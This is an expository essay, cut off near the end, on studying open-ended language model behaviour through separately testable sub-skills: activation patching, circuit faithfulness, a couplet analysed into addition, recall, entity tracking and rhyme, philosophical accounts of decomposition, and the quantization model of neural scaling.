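# Studying open-ended language model behaviour through separately testable sub-skills

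## What open-ended behaviour is and how mechanisms are studied

Language models are programs that continue text, for example by answering a question or writing the second line of a poem. Mechanistic interpretability is the field of research that tries to explain such outputs by finding which parts of a model produce them and how. Much of its best-known work concerns small tasks with one right answer, such as adding two numbers or naming the city a landmark is in. Here, "open-ended behaviour" means producing text that could have many acceptable versions and no single correct one, such as a story, a poem or a long argument. Researchers who want to explain this behaviour often start with one of its sub-skills, such as finding a rhyme or keeping track of who holds what, because they can elicit and score a sub-skill on its own.

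*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) separates the two kinds of task by whether their answers can be listed. If the list is finite, a program can check an output by matching strings. For tasks with infinitely many answers, the paper uses a classifier to decide whether two answers are equivalent and a reward model, a network that scores answers for quality, in place of an answer key. Open-endedness also comes in degrees. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), annotators rated user queries in the INFINITY-CHAT collection and judged that 81.27% of them allowed three or more reasonable answers and 34.66% more than twenty, though their ratings of individual prompts varied. The term "open-ended" describes the task, and a model's answers may be much less varied than the task permits. Across 42 models, responses to the more open prompts were almost as similar to one another as responses to the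 less open ones (average similarity of 0.800 against 0.837).

### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes them as taking in a sequence of tokens (words, word fragments and special characters) and outputting new tokens one at a time. The model computes each new token from all the text so far, including its own earlier output.

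At every token position the model keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream. It begins as an encoding of the token, and each layer reads it and adds to it, so its final state is a sum of many contributions. Most of these come from attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. An attention head moves information between positions. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", for example, certain heads carry the name "Mary" to the last position, where the model uses it to predict the next word. An MLP layer is a set of artificial neurons that works within a single position, for instance by turning an encoding of "Colosseum" into information about Rome. The values that all these components take on a particular text are the model's activations.

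The model uses the final residual stream to compute a logit for every token in its vocabulary, which is a raw score for how well that token would come next. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. The ratio between the probabilities of two tokens is *e* raised to the difference between their logits, so a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable.

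A circuit is a subgraph of these components that a researcher proposes as the mechanism for a given behaviour. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe a very small hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the mixture of the two words and raises the logit of "Prize", and nothing else in the model matters. Heimersheim and Nanda note that real circuits are typically much messier.

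Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train an auxiliary network to redescribe the activations as a combination of features. Features are directions in the activations that each tend to stand for one concept. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that replaces the MLP layers with features, only a few of which are active at once. Lindsey and colleagues used one with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic production model, and found a group of features for the state of Texas.

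### Reading and changing the inside of a model

The least invasive tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read information out of the activations. They might train one to tell, halfway through a story, whether a character still has her key. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) illustrates this difference between presence and use. It identifies 27,122 neurons whose activity distinguishes literary prose from AI-generated prose, but systematically removing them often improved the literary quality of the model's output.

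Removing a component in this way is called ablation. The researcher replaces an activation with zero, or with its average over a dataset, and checks what the model then gets wrong. Ablation shows that an answer depends on the activation, but not which information in the activation it depends on. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the activations on "The Colosseum is in" carry the information that the sentence is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the sentence states a location. Losing any of these could make the model's answer wrong.

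Activation patching is more selective. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one activation with the saved value. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark. The researcher then repeats the procedure for other layers and positions. This works because the prompts form a minimal pair, meaning they differ only in the property being studied. If the Louvre prompt were replaced with an Italian translation of the Colosseum sentence, the same procedure would instead locate where the model represents the language of the text.

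The direction of the swap also matters. The prompt that yields the behaviour is called clean, and its partner corrupted. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests which are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests which are necessary for it. In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, with random words as the corrupted prompt, restoring the neuron's clean output is enough to bring back "Prize". Restoring the attention head's clean output is not, because "Peace" is still missing. Corrupting either one breaks the completion. A researcher who ran only the restoring experiment would therefore find the neuron but miss the attention head it depends on.

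Researchers steer a model by adding a direction to its activations, or strengthening a feature, to push the output towards some property. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the completion changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model had used an internal representation of the state to produce the capital.

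### What these methods ask of a task

Patching experiments usually measure how far the output has moved by the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends this measure. Heimersheim and Nanda also recommend it, because the residual stream is a sum and each component therefore adds a roughly fixed amount to the difference, whatever the others do. Probabilities lack this property, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. The subtraction also cancels anything that favours both answers equally, such as a component that only predicts the name of a city.

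Circuit studies build on the same quantity. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, measure the faithfulness of a circuit C as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference between the correct label and the counterfactual one, G is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with all the circuit components ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone matches the full model, and 0 that it does no better than the ablated baseline. Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, set out to explain a model's responses to individual user queries, which is closer to ordinary use. They too need a corrupted version of each query, and their test cases are sums, sentence completions and multiple-choice questions, all with a correct answer. Even *Conversations* (2025), which is about steering dialogue, locates the activations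 to change by comparing one desired token with one undesired token on a clean and a corrupted prompt.

Researchers study short prompts largely because longer text takes much more work to analyse. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) maps the steps behind a single output token on a single prompt. These maps, called attribution graphs, can have millions of connections even when the prompt is short. A page of prose has hundreds of output tokens, each of which depends on all the earlier ones. Bogdan and Macar, who study the long reasoning texts that some models write before answering, therefore analyse whole sentences, of which a text has ten to thirty times fewer than tokens.

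A story meets none of these requirements. Any of several hundred words could follow "She opened the door and", and the quality of the story does not depend on which one does. No minimal pair changes a story's quality while keeping everything else the same. A researcher can ask for a gripping story and then for a dull one, but the two texts diverge within a few words, and after that there are no matching positions to swap between. A long argument may at least end in a checkable conclusion, but many lines of reasoning can lead to it, and some of them are bad.

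Patching also leaves out whatever the two prompts have in common. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two sentences about the countries that Angela Merkel and Joe Biden lead. Patching between them finds components that distinguish the two politicians but misses any that respond to political leaders in general. Similarly, a comparison of two stories would miss much of what makes them stories. The results also don't extend beyond the kind of prompt that produced them.

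One way to study open-ended text without an answer key is to score some property of the whole text. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) does this with "narrativity", the degree to which a text is a narrative. Ablating selected features lowered the narrativity of the stories a model generated. It also harmed performance on story completion and questions about narratives more than random ablation did, with no comparable harm on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. This is progress on a behavioural target, the measurable property that a study sets out to explain. However, narrativity does not measure quality, and a tedious story can score highly on it.

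### A couplet and its sub-skills

The alternative is to take the text apart. Suppose a model has written these two lines:

> On the ninth of May in Paris, Ana hid the key;
> three days on, the twelfth, she threw it in the Seine for me.

At least four sub-skills go into them, and for each a researcher could try to design a minimal pair and a score.

| Sub-skill | Where the couplet needs it | Change to the prompt | Score |
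|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | "twelfth" | "ninth" becomes "tenth" | logit of "twelfth" minus logit of "thirteenth" |
| Factual recall | "Seine" | "Paris" becomes "London" | logit of "Seine" minus logit of "Thames" |
| Entity tracking | "it" | "key" becomes "ring", with "What she threw away was the" added at the end | logit of "key" minus logit of "ring" |
| Rhyme | "me" | "key" becomes "ring" | logits of words that rhyme with "key" minus logits of words that rhyme with "ring" |

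Addition and recall fit the methods well. Entity tracking needs an extra sentence, because "it" would be the right pronoun for a key or a ring, so the couplet alone does not show whether the model has kept track of the object. Rhyme has no single right token, since "sea" and "free" would work as well as "me". In the table, changing "key" to "ring" alters both the object and the rhyme, so the pair is not minimal for either. Swapping "key" for "tea" would change only the object, and reordering the first line to end on "hid" would change only the rhyme.

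Even the clean tests are narrower than the writing they came from. After "she threw it in the", the text could have continued with "river" or "fire". The difference between "Seine" and "Thames" measures whether the model associates Paris with its river, but not why it named a river at all.

Even if every test succeeded, the four sub-skills would not explain why Ana throws away a key she has only just hidden, or why a "me" appears in the last two words. They also would not settle whether the lines are any good. A reader may find the "me" intriguing or suspect that it is there for the rhyme. The dates make the couplet sound like a police report, and readers may disagree about whether that suits it. Both lines have thirteen syllables, so metre is an obvious candidate for a fifth sub-skill, and someone else might divide the couplet quite differently.

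A researcher names a sub-skill by looking at behaviour, whereas a mechanism is a fact about the model's internal parts and their causal relations, and it exists whether or not anyone has named it. Rai and colleagues note that a task in circuit research is likewise a human-defined concept, which nobody specifies formally and which a dataset of examples stands in for. They then show how much the resulting circuit depends on that dataset. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit found on sums such as "10 + 50 =" scored −0.17 for faithfulness on a test of which object is in which box, and the circuit for the boxes scored only 0.12 on the sums. The two tasks evidently rely on different mechanisms. Yet when the researchers mixed the two datasets half and half, the standard procedure returned one circuit, with a faithfulness of 0.92 on the sums and 0.70 on the boxes. About 55% of its connections came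 from the box circuit alone and 15% from the addition circuit alone. A circuit can therefore score well on the usual measure without matching any skill that a researcher would think to name.

A single answer can also have more than one source. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues found both the route through Texas and direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin". The word "twelfth" in the couplet might come from adding three to nine, from a memorised run of dates, or from both. Calling it addition describes what the line requires but not how the model produces the word. Sub-skills may still be a good guide to mechanisms, but that depends on four assumptions: researchers can score the parts separately, each named sub-skill corresponds to one mechanism, a mechanism found in a test prompt also works in free text, and accounts of the parts predict the whole.

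## The case for studying one sub-skill at a time

The step from "Paris" to "Seine" is much easier to study than the whole couplet about Ana. Researchers can score it by comparing "Seine" with "Thames", and two people who run the same model on the same prompt will get the same number, whereas two readers may never agree on whether the couplet is good. Replacing only "Paris" with "London" gives a minimal pair, so any change in the score comes from the city.

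An experiment can also show that a causal claim about the narrow question is false. Suppose the researcher thinks a particular attention head carries information about the city to the position where the model chooses the river. Patching in that head's activation from the London prompt should then raise "Thames" above "Seine". If "Seine" still ranks higher, the claim is wrong or at least incomplete. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines the field as the study of explanations that are, among other things, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. It is hard to think of an experiment that could disprove the claim that a model writes good verse because its training data contained a lot of it.

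Other researchers can look for a small, exactly defined behaviour in their own models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, did this with "1-back" attention heads, which attend from each token to the one just before it. Trott studied four sizes of Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same data. The sizes ranged from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and each had nine training runs from different random starting points. Trott measured how strongly every head attended to the preceding token in ten English stories. Across runs, strong 1-back heads appeared after about a thousand training steps. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score. The heads' positions in the network varied much more. Trott notes that an attention pattern is necessary but not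 sufficient evidence of what a head does, so the study repeats an observation about components but does not yet verify a mechanism.

Findings of this kind can also build on one another. A head that attends to the previous token is one half of an induction circuit, which detects that the current token has occurred before and predicts whatever followed it then. After "Ana hid the key. Then Ana", such a circuit favours "hid". Researchers have found induction heads in models of various sizes, at similar stages of training and similar relative depths. They then asked whether these heads help models learn a task from examples in the prompt, which is still disputed. But *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as still largely qualitative, with few simple governing laws. Trott also suggests that the concept of an induction head may have succeeded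 because it is defined by sequences of tokens, which models actually process, rather than by abstract human concepts. If so, similar success may be harder to achieve in the study of writing, because rhyme and entity tracking are abstract human concepts.

### Simon on weak links between parts

These advantages matter little if the parts of a model's behaviour cannot be separated. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon gave a general reason to expect that complex systems can be separated into parts. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its subsystems are strong and those between them are weak but not negligible.

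Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start every cubicle has a different temperature. A few hours later the cubicles within each room are almost equally warm, but the rooms still differ, and the whole building takes days to even out. Simon describes the building with a matrix whose entries r<sub>ij</sub> give the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of difference between them. In his illustration the entries are 100 for neighbours in the same room and only 1 or 2 for neighbours on either side of a room wall. In any system whose matrix has this pattern, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run, when one thermometer per room is enough to describe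 the building.

If a language model's mechanisms for recall, rhyme and so on affected each other only through their overall results, a researcher could study how the model gets from "Paris" to "Seine" without studying the inner workings of rhyme. The rhyme mechanism would influence the choice of river only through its result, perhaps a preference for certain endings.

Simon thought nearly decomposable systems were common in nature, but he did not claim that every system is one. He noted that nearly decomposable matrices are a tiny share of all conceivable matrices. He also allowed for exceptions within a system. An economy, for example, divides fairly well into industries, but consumption is strongly linked to most of them and needs separate treatment. The residual stream could be a similar exception, since all the layers share it. Paul Cilliers, in an introduction to a reprint of the paper,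 still finds Simon a little optimistic. The connections between subsystems are nonlinear, which makes their effects hard to predict in any general way, so a weak connection may matter more than its strength suggests.

Simon thought such systems were common because of how complex systems evolve. He imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches each have about 1,000 parts. Tempus has to assemble each watch without stopping, because an unfinished watch falls apart if he is interrupted. Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, so an interruption destroys only the one he is working on. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption with each part added, Tempus takes about four thousand times as long as Hora to finish a watch. Complex systems that evolve should likewise tend to consist of stable subsystems, because systems without them rarely have time to form.

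It is doubtful how far this argument applies to language models, because training adjusts a network's parameters together instead of assembling finished pieces. Some researchers think training produces discrete units of skill, or quanta, but that is a separate hypothesis with its own evidence. The argument has a gap even in biology, as the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson explain in *Discovering Complexity* (1993). Parts that evolve side by side can specialise and come to depend on one another, so a system may arise because it is decomposable and then become less so. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) predicts similar interdependence in neural networks from the start, because training pushes a highly connected network to represent more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons.

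### Cummins on capacities and their organisation

Near-decomposability describes how strongly parts interact, but not what it would mean to explain a capacity such as writing verse. Robert Cummins, in *Functional Analysis* (1975), proposed that scientists often explain a capacity by breaking it down into simpler capacities and showing how exercising those in an organised way amounts to exercising the original one. For example, an assembly line can produce a car because each station can perform its own task and the tasks follow a certain order. An explanation of how the line produces a car must include both the tasks and their order.

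The simpler capacities may belong to components, like the stations on the line, or to the whole system. Cummins illustrates the second case with a person who knows nothing about cooking but bakes a cake by following a recipe whose steps need no special ability. The four sub-skills of the couplet are more like steps in a recipe than stations on a line, because the whole model recalls the river and finds the rhyme. A researcher who attributes the recall to a circuit is making a further claim, that a particular part of the model does it.

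On this account, a function is always relative to an analysis. The heart functions as a pump in an account of how the circulatory system transports food and oxygen. It also makes the circulatory system's noise throb, but an analysis of that noise would explain very little. The same activity can also have different functions. Stirring may keep a sauce from sticking in one recipe and do something else in another, or later in the same one. Likewise, rhyme closes the second line in the couplet, but in nonsense verse it may decide what the poem is about.

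Cummins also says that an analysis explains more when the simpler capacities are much less sophisticated than the original, when they are of a different type, and when the organisation that combines them is complex. Adding three to nine is far less sophisticated than writing verse and a very different type of thing, so the analysis of the couplet does well on the first two criteria. But Cummins points out that a wide gap between the simple capacities and the complex one needs a sophisticated organisation to close it. The more elementary the sub-skills, the more of the explanation lies in how the model combines them. Testing one sub-skill at a time does not measure that, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to explain writing with such tests alone.

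### Bechtel and Richardson on heuristics that can mislead

Bechtel and Richardson studied how biologists and psychologists have found mechanisms, and they describe two strategies. Decomposition divides a system's activity into a few subordinate functions, on the assumption that these interact very little, or at most additively or linearly. Localisation then identifies each function with a component that performs it. The component need not be in one place, and in a language model it could consist of attention heads and neurons in many layers. Bechtel and Richardson treat both strategies as heuristics, which make a hard problem manageable but do not guarantee the right answer.

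An example from the geneticist Richard Lewontin shows how much the assumption of weak interaction can simplify a problem. Consider a population with *a* variants of the gene at each of *n* sites. Describing its genetic composition takes *n*(*a* − 1) numbers if the sites are independent, and *a*<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 if they are linked. With two variants at each of six sites, that is 6 numbers if they are independent and 63 if they are linked. Similarly, a researcher who can switch ten sub-skills on or off needs ten comparisons if the sub-skills do not interact, but 1,024 combinations if all of them might. The researcher can find out whether the assumption was realistic only afterwards, by seeing how well the simple model approximates the real system.

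Researchers can look for a system's parts by disabling or stimulating components, but both methods can mislead. A radio may start to hum when someone removes a resistor, but this does not show that the resistor's function is to suppress hum. Ablation carries the same risk: if a model stops rhyming when an attention head is removed, that head might only mark where the line ends. Steering, which stimulates a component, can also mislead, because an effect that a researcher can strengthen through a component need not originate there. Bechtel and Richardson recommend using several kinds of interference together, and consider the account complete only when it also explains how the components interact in normal operation.

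The other way is to start with a hypothesis about how the system could do the task. In 1842 Justus Liebig used the chemical composition of food and waste to work out a full account of animal nutrition, in which animals only break substances down. The account fitted his data, but Claude Bernard later showed that animals also synthesise substances. Likewise, the sub-skills that could in principle produce a couplet may not be the ones the model uses, and checking this requires looking inside the model.

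Even when a system has separate parts, they may not match the sub-skills on a researcher's list. Bechtel (1997), in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, discusses the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. As the engine speeds up, a pair of spinning arms swings outwards and begins to close the steam valve. A computer program could regulate the engine too, but through a series of distinct steps. The governor's parts have separate jobs, but these do not match the program's steps. Bechtel concludes that researchers should find out what the parts of a brain do, rather than impose on them a task analysis drawn from what people do with their brains. The advice applies equally to language models. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls the choice of parts a core open problem, because obvious units such as neurons and attention heads often do not match meaningful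 functions.

The heuristics are still useful, largely because their failures are informative. In 1861 Paul Broca attributed articulate speech to a single area of the frontal cortex. In 1874 Carl Wernicke divided language among several areas, and later researchers found feedback in such systems. Each account was specific enough for others to see where it was wrong. Such corrections often eventually lead researchers to what Bechtel and Richardson call an integrated system, in which the organisation of the whole helps determine what each part does, so a part may behave quite differently when studied alone.

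Bechtel argues that decomposition can work even in highly interconnected systems. The macaque visual system has 32 regions with roughly 300 sets of connections, about a third of all those possible, yet some regions process colour and others shape or movement. Silberstein and Chemero, in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, disagree that this always works. They argue that systems neuroscience already contains explanations that violate both the localization and decomposition heuristics. Neither position settles the matter for language models, but the history does support starting with simple parts, provided researchers look for interactions that would prove the decomposition wrong.

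### Two versions of the strategy

Researchers who study one sub-skill at a time may have either of two aims. The more modest is to use the sub-skill as a case study, which yields methods to try later on harder problems and existence proofs, which show that something happens in at least one model. Lindsey and colleagues' Dallas experiment, for instance, showed that a language model can use an unstated intermediate step to reach an answer, a result that would stand even if no other model worked the same way.

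The ambitious version is that studies of separate sub-skills will add up to an account of writing or reasoning. Goals this broad are normal in the field. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) states its ultimate goal as mapping neural network parameters to human-understandable algorithms, though its method looks for components in the parameters and does not start from named skills.

Which version is right matters for oversight. The most consequential outputs are usually long and free-form, such as a report that someone will act on or the reasoning behind a decision, while most of the mechanisms that researchers have verified come from short prompts. If only the modest version holds, those results show that researchers can check some of a model's internal steps, but they give an overseer little reason to think that a similar check on a forty-page report has found everything important.

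The ambitious argument has four premises:

1. Separability: a researcher can score each sub-skill alone, and the score does not depend much on the other sub-skills.
2. Unity: one skill name picks out one mechanism.
3. Transfer: a mechanism found in a test prompt also works when the model writes freely.
4. Recomposition: accounts of the mechanisms and their organisation predict the behaviour of the whole.

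For the couplet, separability claims that the test of recall measures recall whatever the rhyme is doing. Suppose the first line ended in "rain" instead of "key". In the usual English pronunciation "Seine" rhymes with "rain", so recall and rhyme would now both favour it. Let *d*(city, ending) be the logit of "Seine" minus the logit of "Thames". The interaction term, the part of the joint effect that is not the sum of the separate effects, is

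*I* = [*d*(Paris, key) − *d*(London, key)] − [*d*(Paris, rain) − *d*(London, rain)].

If the effects of the two sub-skills add up, changing the city moves the score by the same amount with either ending, and *I* is zero. If changing the city moved the score by 6 with "key" and by only 1 with "rain", *I* would be 5, almost as large as the effect the researcher set out to measure. Interactions of that size across many such pairs would refute separability.

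Unity means that the model does the same addition to write "twelfth" in the couplet as it does to answer "9 + 3 =". A researcher could refute this by ablating the components that the model needs for the sum and finding that it still writes "twelfth". The name "addition" would then cover at least two mechanisms. Finding a single circuit is weaker evidence for unity than it may seem, as Rai and colleagues' joint circuit for sums and boxes showed.

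The transfer premise is that whatever makes the model favour "Seine" over "Thames" on the test prompt also operates when it writes a poem about Paris outside any test. If researchers disabled that mechanism while the model was writing such poems and it still named the right river just as often, the premise would fail. Trott's results on 1-back heads do not bear directly on this premise, because they concern whether a finding in one model holds in another, and the models were reading stories, not writing them.

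Recomposition is the most demanding premise. A researcher with accounts of addition, recall, entity tracking and rhyme, and of how the model organises them, should be able to predict facts about the whole couplet, such as how it would change if the rhyme and recall mechanisms both failed. The premise would be false if each account were correct on its own but together they did not improve the researcher's predictions. Allen Newell made a similar criticism of experimental psychology in 1973, that its answers to small questions were not adding up. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) argues that researchers should explicitly aim for compositional explanations, but its formal results concern how to decompose a network, and it leaves the description and validation of the parts for separate treatment.

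The modest version doesn't assume unity, transfer or recomposition. It assumes only that the sub-skill under study is separable on the prompts the study uses. A researcher can learn how one model gets from "Paris" to "Seine" even if "recall" turns out to name five mechanisms and the model uses a different one in its poems. But researchers can easily slip from the modest version into the stronger one. Someone who finds a rhyme circuit on fifty test couplets and then describes it as the way the model rhymes has assumed both unity and transfer.

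## The view that models learn discrete skills

The ambitious argument would be easier to defend if a model's abilities came in separate pieces. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that they do.

Michaud and colleagues started from how models improve with size. A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token, so the loss is near zero after a confident correct prediction and large when the model gave the token a very low probability. Averaged over a lot of text, loss falls smoothly and predictably as models grow. Individual abilities can improve much more abruptly, and a larger model sometimes succeeds at a task on which all the smaller ones fail. Michaud and colleagues suggested that a model learns a huge number of small skills, each all at once, and that averaging smooths out the jumps.

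They called these skills quanta, after Max Planck's assumption in 1900 that energy comes in discrete chunks. A quantum is an indivisible module that retrieves a fact, carries out an algorithm or supplies some other basic skill. The Quantization Hypothesis consists of three conjectures:

1. Many prediction problems, including the prediction of text, break down into a list of quanta. A model has either learned a given quantum or not, and its performance depends on which ones it has learned.
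2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. A larger model gets further down the same list.
3. The frequency with which predictions use each quantum follows a power law.

If the hypothesis is literally true, most of the ambitious argument's premises follow. Quanta are separate by definition, and each is a single mechanism. Models learn them by predicting ordinary text, so they should also operate on ordinary text and not only on test prompts. But the hypothesis doesn't imply that quanta match the skills researchers name, and a skill such as "rhyme" might cover hundreds of quanta.

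### Why many small jumps make a smooth curve

Number the quanta from the most used to the least used. The probability that a randomly chosen prediction uses quantum *k* is

*p*<sub>k</sub> = *k*<sup>−(α+1)</sup> / ζ(α+1),

where α is a positive constant and ζ(α+1) is the sum of *k*<sup>−(α+1)</sup> over all *k*, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Michaud and colleagues assume for the derivation that every prediction is monogenic, meaning that it depends on at most one quantum, as cystic fibrosis depends on a single gene. The loss on a prediction is *b* before the model has learned the relevant quantum and *a* afterwards. A model that has learned the first *n* quanta then has an average loss of

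*L*<sub>n</sub> = *a*(*p*<sub>1</sub> + … + *p*<sub>n</sub>) + *b*(*p*<sub>n+1</sub> + *p*<sub>n+2</sub> + …) = *a* + (*b* − *a*)(*p*<sub>n+1</sub> + *p*<sub>n+2</sub> + …).

A model that had learned every quantum would still have a loss of *a*, so the second term is the excess loss. The sum in it runs over all the quanta the model has yet to learn. For large *n* this sum is close to the area under the curve *x*<sup>−(α+1)</sup> from *n* to infinity, divided by ζ(α+1). That area is *n*<sup>−α</sup>/α, which gives

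*L*<sub>n</sub> − *a* ≈ (*b* − *a*) *n*<sup>−α</sup> / (α ζ(α+1)).

The excess loss therefore falls as *n*<sup>−α</sup>. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the number of quanta a model can hold is proportional to its parameter count, so the excess loss falls as the parameter count to the power −α.

Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for Pythia, the family of open models that Trott also studied. At that exponent, increasing the parameters tenfold reduces the excess loss by about 17% (10<sup>−0.083</sup> ≈ 0.83). Halving the excess loss would take more than four thousand times as many parameters.

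Training data can also limit how many quanta a model learns. Suppose a model learns a quantum only after seeing it used some fixed number of times. In a dataset of *D* examples, quantum *k* is used about *Dp*<sub>k</sub> times, so the number of quanta learned grows as *D*<sup>1/(α+1)</sup>. The excess loss then falls as *D*<sup>−α/(α+1)</sup>, slightly more slowly than it does with parameters. Michaud and colleagues compared this prediction with exponents from earlier studies and found the data too messy to confirm or refute it.

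### Evidence from parities and from text

Their first experiment used multitask sparse parity, a task built from separate skills. Each input has 500 control bits, exactly one of which is on, followed by 100 task bits. The control bit that is on selects one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask is to compute the parity of its own three task bits, which is 0 if an even number of them are 1, and 1 otherwise. The subtask frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4.

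Michaud and colleagues trained small networks with one hidden layer on this task. The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped, and the networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. Because the drops came at different times, the average loss followed a smooth power law. The exponents matched the theory less well. The predicted exponent for training time was about 0.29, but the measured one was about 0.45, because rare subtasks took less extra time than expected. The experiment shows that discrete skills can produce a smooth scaling curve, at least when the data consist of separate tasks, but it doesn't show whether ordinary text has this structure.

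The researchers measured the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about ten million tokens of text. The average loss of the six smaller models followed a power law with exponent 0.083. The seventh and largest model did not fit, and they left it out of the estimate. On some individual tokens, the loss fell sharply at one model size, as expected if the prediction is monogenic, meaning that it depends on a single quantum. More often, the loss fell at several sizes, which they interpreted as a sign that the prediction is polygenic and depends on many quanta.

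The word "Seine" in the couplet about Ana would probably be polygenic. A model might get better at predicting it in steps, as it learns that a noun usually follows "in the", then that people throw things into water, and then that the Seine runs through Paris.

Michaud and colleagues also tried to find the quanta in a trained model. For each token, they computed the gradient of the loss, a list of numbers showing how a slight change in each parameter would affect the loss. If two predictions rely on the same module, their gradients should be similar. The researchers compared the gradients of 10,000 tokens in the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters outside its vocabulary tables, and used the similarities to sort the tokens into 400 groups.

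Many, but not all, of the groups made sense. One consisted of continuations of numerical sequences. Most of the others involved predicting the same token each time, usually for a recognisable reason. The researchers also applied the method to a model trained on simple stories. One group there contained the comma after phrases such as "a few moments later", and another contained nouns that the story had already mentioned, which is at least close to entity tracking.

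If the groups are quanta, their sizes should follow the power law too. The measured exponent implies a slope of −1.08 on a logarithmic plot of size against rank. The researchers found −1.24 and put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but does little to confirm it. The same procedure gave about −1.1 on the parity task, where they knew the true slope was −1.4.

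The choice of tokens is a more serious limitation for the study of writing. The researchers included only tokens with a loss below 0.1 nats, so the model had to give the correct token a probability of more than 90%. No single word should be that probable after "She opened the door and". The groups therefore cover the predictable parts of a text, such as punctuation and set phrases, and leave out nearly all the points where a writer has a real choice.

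### Understanding a model by listing its quanta

Michaud and colleagues write that if the hypothesis is correct, understanding a network "reduces to enumerating its quanta." Researchers could perhaps translate each quantum into something like computer code and eventually run the code instead of the network. The paper compares this picture to Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind*, in which a mind consists of many agents that are individually mindless.

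A full list of the skills would be very long. With α = 0.083, the formula implies that a model that had learned the million most common quanta would still have about 30% of the excess loss it started with. Learning the next nine million would reduce that only to about 25%. A researcher who described every common skill would still miss much of what separates a good model from a mediocre one, and the rare skills may matter especially for writing that isn't formulaic.

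If most predictions are polygenic, a list of quanta would also leave out how the quanta are organised, which Cummins's account of explanation requires. Michaud and colleagues suppose that several quanta improve a prediction additively, in which case a researcher could still measure each one's contribution separately. But the gradual curves on single tokens do not show that the contributions add up, and whether they do is part of the recomposition problem.

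The researchers acknowledge these weaknesses. They say the clustering method's assumption that each token is monogenic is likely unrealistic, and their loss curves also suggest this. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. Language models typically seem to improve gradually, and the researchers concede that a smooth underlying process could explain this more simply than many hidden jumps. Even the sharp drops in loss on some tokens could be noise, because they had only one training run for each model size.

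Polygenic predictions also make the hypothesis hard to refute from loss curves. A sharp drop is attributed to one quantum and a gradual decline to many, so almost any falling curve is compatible with the hypothesis. Better evidence would have to come from inside the model or from the course of training.

Later research bears on two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first, discreteness, is that a model has either learned a skill or not. The second, independence, is that learning one skill neither helps nor hinders learning another, so frequency alone determines the order in which the model learns them.

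Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, showed that the scaling exponents do not require discreteness. They kept the separate parity skills but let each one grow gradually. In their model the strength of skill *k* after training time *T*, as a share of its final value, is

1 / (1 + *c* e<sup>−*rp*<sub>k</sub>*T*</sup>),

where *c* depends on the skill's starting strength and *r* is a learning rate. This is an S-shaped curve without any moment at which the skill switches on. The model still yields the same exponents for parameters, data and training time as the quanta model. After Nam and colleagues calibrated it on one skill, it also predicted when a small neural network would learn four others. It offers no evidence for independence, because the skills in it are independent by assumption. It does weaken the evidence for discreteness,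 since researchers could see exactly the same power laws if every skill developed continuously.

### Skills that depend on other skills

Two of the original researchers later tested a version of the parity task in which the skills are related. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, allowed several control bits to be on at once. The correct answer is then the parity of all the task bits that the selected subtasks use. Their main experiment had four atomic subtasks, each with its own four bits, and a composite task that combined all sixteen bits.

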